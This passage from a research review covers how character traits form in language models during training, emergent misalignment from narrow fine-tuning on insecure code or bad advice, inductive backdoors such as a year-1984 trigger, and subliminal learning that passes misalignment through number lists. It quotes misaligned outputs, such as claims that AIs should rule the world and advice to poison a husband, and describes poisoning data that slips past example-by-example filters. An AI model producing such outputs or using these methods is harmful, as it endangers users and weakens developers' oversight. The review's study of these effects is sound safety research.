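SFT made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, probably because the example responses are polite, but easier to steer towards the other three traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only with DPO, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. The researchers suspect that steering towards evil became easier after SFT because the direction is easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That could explain the results of tests that used a direction extracted from each version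 of the model, but not a rise in the transfer tests, which always used the base model's direction.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different data and a different training recipe. They could extract directions from its earliest public checkpoint, and the directions again became more similar to their final versions during pretraining. But that checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training, so it can't be used to confirm that traits form as early as they did in OLMo 3. Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo 3, which suggests that the order of the traits may vary between models. Directions for impoliteness and sycophancy from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant. But directions for evil, the trait that matters most for safety, had almost no effect on it when they came from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion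 training tokens.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene on traits during pretraining, especially early on. Their results make this worth trying but do not show that it would work, because the study did not change any training data. A direction that forms early might form again even if a developer removed the passages that produced it, as the circle of months did when researchers deleted the direct links between months. Writing a persona into pretraining documents is a more direct test.

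### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training brings out one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. On this view, the traits of that character, the Assistant, largely explain how the finished system behaves.

In its strictest form, the account treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the base model gives equal odds to a courteous assistant and a curt one, and that a courteous assistant is four times as likely to write a certain polite reply. Bayes' rule gives

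new odds = old odds × (probability of the reply if courteous / probability of the reply if curt).

One such reply moves the odds to 4 to 1, and three move them to 64 to 1. Everything else the model associates with courteous people also becomes more likely. Marks and colleagues find this version too strong, partly because some internal features exist only after post-training. These features often relate to behaviours such as refusing requests, and they made up less than 1% of all features in one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite.

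The results from OLMo 3 support the claim that the ingredients come from pretraining. The four directions existed before any assistant training, and most of them kept working after it. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers reading a model's activations detected emotion equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, although post-training rearranged the geometry. Marks and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues on a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble an assistant.

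None of this tests the claim about selection, because a trait is only part of a character, and the old directions would still work if post-training had built new goals that used them. A proper test would vary the post-training examples and check whether traits absent from the examples change as they would in a person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not do this because they studied only one post-training sequence per model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes another test, which measures how much of a finished model's behaviour researchers can learn by questioning the base model. If the persona selection model is right, they should be able to learn a lot of it this way, or all of it if the strongest form of the theory is right.

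An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants, gives a reason to doubt the strongest form. Marks and colleagues gave the model a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a probability problem about dice, and on tails, they would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model usually stayed near even odds. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about events outside the Assistant's control. The Assistant's preferences may have affected text the model writes in other roles, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

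### High scores from an untrained model

A direction can seem to exist in a model before any training. Researchers looked for directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished assistant. They used seven categories of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, with 1,000 training examples for each. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

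The directions scored around 0.9 or higher even when the model's weights were close to random. The model could not have understood harm at that point, but its lookup table already gave every token a different random vector. Let **e**_w be the vector for word w, and let p_w and q_w be the word's share of the harmful and harmless text. If we ignore the layers, the difference of means is

**d** = Σ (p_w − q_w) **e**_w.

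Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so with vectors of length 1, the reading for a new request is close to the average of p_w − q_w over its words. The direction therefore only measures how much more common those words are in the harmful text than in the harmless text. If "steal" makes up 1% of the harmful text and never occurs in the harmless text, each use adds 0.01 to the total before averaging.

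The researchers checked this by rewriting the test requests with different vocabulary. Early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The clearest result came when they paired harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The untrained model scored close to chance, and the score rose fairly steadily during training. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless versions, high early scores returned, so differences in sentence structure can produce high scores, as differences in vocabulary can.

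When used for steering, the earliest directions also made the finished assistant incoherent or failed to control its refusals reliably. Directions became usable from about 100,000 training steps, or roughly 420 billion tokens, and those extracted after post-training worked much better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got usable trait directions from the same model after 13 billion tokens, but the two figures are hard to compare. Their experiment concerns the character of the model's own writing rather than requests and refusals, and the steering test for harmfulness covered only six checkpoints.

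The harmfulness directions also rotated more between the base model and SFT than at any other transition. Post-training can evidently change some directions a lot, even if it leaves others usable.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used steering and shuffled labels, so a tally of words in the prompts could not alone have produced their results, but vocabulary may still have contributed. A direction that only made violent words more likely would also raise a score for evil, and could produce text like the early continuation about killing competitors. Testing the direction on harmless passages full of violent words, such as a surgeon's notes or a history of a war, would help show whether it represents cruelty or only violent vocabulary.

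### Expansion and compression

The four traits are a tiny sample of what a model represents. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations use overall. If p_i is the share of the variation along the ith main direction, their measure, the effective rank, is

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

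If two directions each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4.

In OLMo 2 and in Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, the effective rank dropped quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose two- or threefold, then fell again. The models' predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences best near the end of the rise. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the later fall. The training loss went down almost continuously and did not reflect these changes.

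Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a very small model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, the representations only expanded. Language models normally meet both conditions, so a developer could reasonably expect the same sequence in a new model. The timing and number of phases are less certain, because the larger OLMo 2 model may have begun another expansion late in training.

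A model could lose a direction for kindness, gain one for cruelty, and keep the same effective rank, so the rank does not identify the dimensions. Models also rely on their weaker directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in a small Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%, while removing the strongest ones made little difference. A short list of the most prominent dimensions may therefore be too little to describe a model's behaviour.

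Li and colleagues measured effective rank during the post-training of Tülu 3.1, a Llama-based model. SFT and DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, probably because its attempts had become less varied. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, so lowering the rank by some other means might not have the same effect.

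A model can have more dimensions without its concepts becoming less human. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models with questions such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. It used 35,000 answers per model to map how similar 128 objects were to one another, then compared each map with one based on the judgments of more than 12,000 people. Instruction tuning was the best predictor of a close match, ahead of the width of the network and the length of text it could handle. Larger models matched people better on average, but size had no clear effect after controlling for the other factors. Instruction-tuned models also matched people better on 213 emotion words.

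Only a few model families had checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In these, SFT and DPO brought the maps closer to the human one, and reinforcement learning changed them less. But Studdiford and colleagues built their maps from the models' answers, not their activations. An instruction-tuned model is better at answering questions, so its map may be more accurate even if its internal concepts have not changed. They also found notably human-like structure in fastText, a simple word-embedding model with no instruction tuning. Much of the structure may therefore be present before post-training, and post-training may make it easier for a model to use in its answers.

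### Sudden switches between checkpoints

A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its average scores change smoothly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a shallow pattern or work out the task. In one test, a model sees three correct sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81% of these questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests changed smoothly.

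Similar switches between checkpoints affected character. In one test, Wen and colleagues gave models 90 innocuous facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, and asked who the person was. Only some checkpoints connected the facts. The amount of broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on insecure code also changed suddenly between checkpoints. The same fine-tuning data can therefore have different effects on two versions of a model that score equally well on the usual measures.

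One more training step barely changed the behaviour, so the switches weren't just noise between steps. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the switches but didn't eliminate them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for limited room in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which one wins. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, they wrote that the data "decides" the winner, but they changed this to "may decide" in the September version.

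The 17 checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used would probably miss switches like these. Late in pretraining, their checkpoints were more than a trillion tokens apart, while the collapse in the subtraction test began and ended within 40 billion tokens. A trait direction might persist through such a switch while the model stops using it, or the direction itself might briefly break down. Extracting directions just before, during and after a collapse would show which happens.

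Wen and colleagues also tried to predict how well checkpoints would generalize from the complexity of their activations and gradients. The average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but these came from picking the best layer for each measure, and random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.4 under the same selection. Checkpoints that generalized well could have a high or a low activation rank. These results count against forecasting behaviour from the phases of expansion and compression, and against any simple rule that less complex solutions generalize better.

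They had more success with control. They continued pretraining one checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model on text from periods when the model had moved towards either doing the subtraction or following the pattern. The model settled into whichever behaviour they had chosen, while ordinary, randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. This was a preliminary experiment on a single arithmetic test, and they needed a finished training run to know which text to use.

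## Narrow training on bad advice or insecure code that changes a model broadly

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a small, specialized dataset changing a model's whole character. This is the broad misbehaviour that varied so much between checkpoints in Wen and colleagues' tests. It surprised its discoverers and the colleagues they consulted, but later experiments have found that it follows fairly regular patterns.

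### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, came across the effect in 2025 while studying how well models can describe themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had already trained models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

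For the next experiment, the researchers collected 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. The replies did not mention the flaws. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, which made the researchers wonder what else had changed.

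When Betley and colleagues asked the model for a napalm recipe, it refused. But in reply to harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should rule the world and suggested that a user who complained about a husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. The lower figure is fairer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, whereas they fixed the 48 in advance.

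Several comparisons tie the effect to the flawed code. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and training on secure code did not produce them. Models trained to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code models, so a general loosening of restraint does not explain the result. The misalignment did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security.

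Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect to fine-tuning on insecure code. The resulting model responded "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate" when asked how to make money quickly.

### What the experts expected

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers, showing them a long list of possible experiments and outcomes with the real ones mixed in and asking how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, who later investigated the causes of emergent misalignment, describe the survey as pre-registered and say that experts failed to predict the result. They take this as a sign of how poorly anyone understands what models learn from their data.

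This survey is the main direct evidence that the results of training surprise people. It is better evidence than an anecdote because respondents rated the outcomes without knowing which were real. But they rated surprise rather than probability, so the survey does not show how far off their forecasts would have been. Betley and colleagues also ran it about a result that had already surprised them. Fine-tuning that does what everyone expects seldom leads to a paper, so the survey cannot show how often experts misjudge fine-tuning in general.

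The broad change surprised experts, but it may still follow a rule that nobody has found yet. To find out, researchers have varied the models and the data, and looked inside the models that changed.

### Which models and which data

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun.

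The effect appeared in GPT-4o but not in most of the open models tested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice, changing only the random seed. Two became misaligned both times, and three became misaligned once. For those three, a prediction based on the model, the data and every setting except the seed would have been wrong about half the time. Larger models tended to become more severely misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), but the few models above 200 billion weights account for most of that correlation, and the size of GPT-4o is an estimate.

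Bad advice misaligns models more reliably than insecure code does. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, though some of their test sentences concern human safety, which is close to the subject of the training. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets misaligned GPT-4o to a similar degree, but correct answers to the same questions did not misalign it. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

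Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones, so removing only the obvious errors from a dataset gives little protection. Wang and colleagues also found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had. The effect therefore can't come only from fine-tuning weakening the safety training.

A follow-up experiment replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded models for giving incorrect advice. Example answers written by a model told to be wrong might pass on traces of a bad character to the model trained on them. A reward is a single number, so it can carry very little of that information. The models still became misaligned, which suggests that models can easily learn general misalignment using the representations they already have.

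In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions from the field of the training data, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a matched model on good answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment showed very different mixes of these behaviours. A forecast that a dataset will misalign a model therefore also needs to cover which of them to expect.

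### A shared direction, within limits

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause inside the models. They calculated the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. This gave very similar directions for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

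If **v** is such a direction, with length 1, an experimenter can remove it from an activation **h** while the model runs:

**h** ← **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**.

The activation then has zero component along **v** and is otherwise unchanged. Removing a direction found in one misaligned model made other models behave better, including models trained on different bad advice. So three datasets on different subjects had moved the model in nearly the same direction, and its misbehaviour depended on that movement.

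However, the three datasets share a format as well as bad intentions, since all of them consist of people asking for advice and getting it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the convergence would hold for data in other formats. In OLMo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, which is no similarity. When the researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as code, keeping the content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction.

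The difference matters when such a direction is used as a safeguard. After training on bad medical advice, OLMo 3.1 gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%.

Changing the format from advice to code, or from code to advice, also reduced the rate of misalignment by about half on average. The "misalignment direction" therefore seems to combine a change of character with a change in response style. This fits the earlier finding that OLMo 3's direction for evil depended on the kind of text it came from.

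### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a finer instrument than a difference of averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, which it picks from a very long list:

**z** ≈ a₁**f**₁ + a₂**f**₂ + a₃**f**₃ + …,

where almost all of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any particular activation. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can often work out what one represents by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

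The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they assumed the important representations form during pretraining. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the 2.1 million features by how much their average activity rose. They tested the top 1,000 by steering the original model with them. Ten features stood out, and subtracting them from misaligned models also reduced the bad behaviour.

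The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others corresponded to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. These features fit the persona selection model's account of how misalignment spreads. On that account, making the toxic character more active makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

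Evidence from other models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

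The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those Wang and colleagues examined. They had selected the feature partly because it rose in nine of the misaligned models, so its behaviour on mixed datasets is better evidence that it could be useful. Misalignment appeared in tests when 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. A developer who monitored it would have a warning that ordinary tests did not give, but only after some of the training had taken place.

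The features also gave some indication of how the models would misbehave. Advice that was obviously wrong activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers. Insecure code produced a different pattern of features, and models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control.

Broad misalignment can be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then retrained it for 35 steps on fewer than 150 examples. Secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model remained more likely to write insecure code after the health advice than after the secure code, so the narrow habit persisted after most of the broad misalignment was gone.

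Li and colleagues object to describing all this as a switch to an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the model's internal space. The instructed models showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and were sometimes more harmful on distant questions. A complete change of character ought to show up whatever the question. The result is still compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training on bad advice makes a villainous character more active, but more so on some questions than on others.

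### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model that has learned to give bad medical advice and a model that has learned to be bad in general can do equally well on a dataset of bad medical advice, so performance on that dataset doesn't distinguish them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this problem more generally, where networks with the same loss behave differently on new inputs because they work differently inside. The practical question is which of these models training will produce.

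Soligo and colleagues took this up in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They began by showing that the narrow solution exists. Ordinary training does not find it, so they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + β × (change in the model's answers on other subjects).

They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities pᵢ and the fine-tuned model gives them qᵢ, one form of the divergence is

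KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the original model chooses a sensible word with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning makes them equally likely. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With a large enough β, a model can only lower its total loss by learning the bad medical advice while leaving its other answers unchanged. The penalized models gave bad medical advice and behaved well elsewhere, so the network was able to learn the bad advice without changing more broadly.

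Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on the medical data. Each solution is a change to the model's weights or activations, with a size and a direction. They defined efficiency as how low the loss gets for a change of a given size. When they scaled the general and narrow changes to the same size, the general one fitted the bad advice better. Training starts from no change and moves in small steps towards lower loss, so a solution that lowers the loss quickly has an advantage from the start.

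They measured stability by adding random noise to each solution and recording how fast the loss rose. The general solution was more stable. When they continued training a narrow solution without the penalty that had kept it narrow, it drifted back towards general misalignment.

These measurements connect with singular learning theory, which describes a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Solutions that tolerate noise lie in broad basins, which have low complexity in this theory. The general solution therefore has lower complexity as well as lower loss. If it has both advantages, no number of further examples of the same kind will make training favour the narrow solution. A developer would have to add either data on which the two solutions behave differently, such as good answers on other subjects, or a penalty with the same effect.

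Badness in general seems to be more efficient to learn than badness in medicine because it is more useful for predicting text. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction has more influence than the medical one on how the model predicts pretraining text. The model needs to distinguish good people and good advice from bad in almost all of that text, so it has a well-developed dimension for this. A dimension that means "harmful, but only about medicine" would be useful much less often.

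Penalizing drift during training can reduce misalignment, but it can also lower accuracy on the intended task. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift (2026)*, a Qwen model trained on another model's responses gave misaligned answers 30% of the time. A moderate KL penalty reduced this to 20%. A strong one reduced it to 4% but lowered accuracy on the intended task by 12 percentage points. A penalty applied only to drift along the unwanted trait's direction reduced the rate to about 6% with no loss of accuracy.

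Efficiency and stability are more useful for explaining the outcome than for predicting it. To compare the two solutions for a new dataset, a developer has to train both, and by then could test the ordinary one directly. The comparison would save work only if results from small changes that take little compute carried over to full-scale training.

### Trying other ways to train

If there are many solutions, a different training procedure might reach a better one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules reduced the steps smoothly, and others repeatedly raised and lowered them to try to move the model from one solution to another.

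They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment. With 24 test questions, the alignment scores in these pairs differed by up to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest difference was about two points, so the larger differences were probably noise. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned solution at the same loss. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, but its results are consistent with the idea that general misalignment is an easy solution for training to reach.

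Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more precise regularity. They fine-tuned five models from four developers' families on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and measured unsafe answers both on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They converted each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale the rates followed a straight line:

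*z*(new subject) = α + β *z*(training subject).

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 10% of questions on the training subject will do so on about 4% of questions on the new one. If the rate on the training subject is 50%, the rate on the new one is 16%, and if it is 90%, the rate is 41%. A developer can fit the line to a few models, then measure another model on the training subject and forecast its rate of unsafe answers on the new one.

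Each pair of subjects had its own line, which the five models mostly shared. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe behaviour. One exception was OLMo 3's line from sports to medicine, which had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The method can replace some of the testing, but the model must still be fine-tuned first.

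The usual settings mostly moved models along the line. Stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, could reduce misalignment on new subjects, as could a lower rank in LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest fixed. But both worked mainly by making the model learn less from the training data. In a Qwen model, these choices changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28, so the model could learn the unsafe medical answers well and still be less misaligned on other subjects. Developers can evidently limit the spread by choosing which layers to train, even if they can't do so by choosing the learning schedule.

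The same method did not work for sycophancy. Models trained to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people about equally on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. A dimension can therefore be general enough to affect other subjects even when the training data covers only one subject and only some layers are trained.

Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with stopping early. In models that became misaligned when trained on insecure code, an average of 93% of the improvement in writing such code came before the misalignment appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the general lesson is easier to learn, which suggests that models should learn it first. The kind of data may explain some of the conflict, because Soligo and colleagues used bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein used medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no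 checkpoint had learned 90% of the task while still behaving well on their alignment test. Their tests could also have missed the start of the change. The toxic persona feature rises while misalignment scores are still zero, so a model stopped at that point might have changed slightly even though it looks fine.

### Forecasting which questions will go wrong

Misaligned models misbehave on only some questions, and the original model's activations partly predict which ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations each test question produced before fine-tuning, and used their values along 150 random directions to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. These values explained between 20 and 50% of the variance in harmlessness scores across questions.

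This is partly a forecast. The activations came from before the training, but the researchers had to fit the prediction to scores from the fine-tuned model before testing it on held-out questions. The original model's activations also can't fully determine which questions the fine-tuned model answers badly, because they are the same whatever data comes next, and training on insecure code leads to bad answers on different questions than training on financial advice does.

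Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts, then measured the distance from that average to each of 822 test questions. Questions closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in models without the fine-tuning.

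A developer could calculate these distances before training anything, so they are the closest thing to a real forecast in the research on emergent misalignment. The correlation of −0.73 is generous, though, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation. The distances also can't be used to predict whether a model will become misaligned, which is what surprised the experts. They only rank questions within a model that will.

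The method also fails when the wording changes slightly. Adding a random token to the end of a question barely changed its meaning but sometimes made the answers much more or less harmful, and distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores predicted them better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

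Narrow training can change a model broadly without making it worse. In one experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, when asked about recent inventions, it mentioned the electrical telegraph.

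The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues may explain how this happens. Each old bird name is evidence for a nineteenth-century writer over a typical modern one. But a modern assistant with a fondness for old bird names would explain the examples just as well, however many the dataset contains. Which explanation the language model adopts therefore depends on pretraining, which includes much more text by Victorians than by modern people who use old-fashioned names only for birds.

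Training on individually harmless facts can also change a model broadly. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner. A model fine-tuned on them adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. None of the answers was objectionable or identified Hitler by itself, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would let all 90 through.

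They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in Terminator 2. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. Nothing in the training data demonstrated those goals. The model drew both the goals and their link to 1984 from its knowledge of the films.

These results make it harder to forecast the effect of a dataset. With bad medical advice, a developer at least knows to check whether the model has become worse. Training on old bird names moves a model along a dimension of historical period, which few safety tests would cover. The outcomes make sense afterwards, and a developer might have guessed some of them by considering who would write such examples. That habit is useful, but it works only if the developer notices the pattern that the model learns from the data.

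### Are the experiments too artificial?

Developers almost never train an assistant on thousands of examples that are all bad in the same way. Such uniform data may produce effects that ordinary training would not, and there is evidence that it leaves unusual traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The differences indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice along its difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

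An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without that access, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with many more chances to question the models. Fine-tuning for ordinary conversation, which uses varied examples, left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every example concerns finance, the model can lower its loss by activating finance-related representations on every input. They tested this by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one part pretraining text to ten parts narrow data reduced the traces considerably, and adding twice as much pretraining text as narrow data mostly removed them. In some models, the mixing also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

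These traces are a good reason to be careful with findings about the internals of narrowly trained models. A direction extracted from one of them may partly represent "everything is about medical advice", which could help explain why the directions that Li and colleagues compared depended so much on format. The traces are a weaker reason to dismiss the misbehaviour, because the mixing experiments used models that had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, and so do not show what happens to misalignment when the traces disappear.

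Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on health advice was enough to misalign it when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong and the rest were correct. A developer who buys or generates data in bulk could plausibly have a similar share of errors in one part of it. Models can also become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks, which is a much more ordinary accident than training on deliberately bad advice. Zhang and colleagues even found some misalignment after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, though the most downvoted answers to the same questions caused more.

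## Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect, and Nature published a fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the experiments on emergent misalignment, by contrast, an expert can see that something is wrong with the insecure code or bad medical advice.

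### A teacher that loves owls

The researchers gave one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (an instruction that applies to the whole conversation) that began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They asked this copy, the "teacher", to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter removed every reply that broke the format, so only digits, spaces and basic punctuation remained. They then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of these lists without giving it the instruction about owls.

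The researchers asked the model for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In these experiments, a "preference" means only how often the model gives a particular answer. Training also raised the rate for four other animals and five kinds of tree.

Training on numbers does not shift preferences by itself. Students trained on lists from an uninstructed copy of the model showed no comparable change. When the teacher was instructed to prefer a different animal, the student named the target animal no more frequently than before training, and often less frequently.

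Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment this way. Their teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed lists containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. A student trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics gave misaligned answers to about 8%, even though a filter had discarded over half of the teacher's solutions and kept only correct ones with no sign of misalignment.

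The researchers read many examples and asked another model to look for hidden references, but neither they nor the model could find the traits in the data. They also put the lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, and its preferences did not change.

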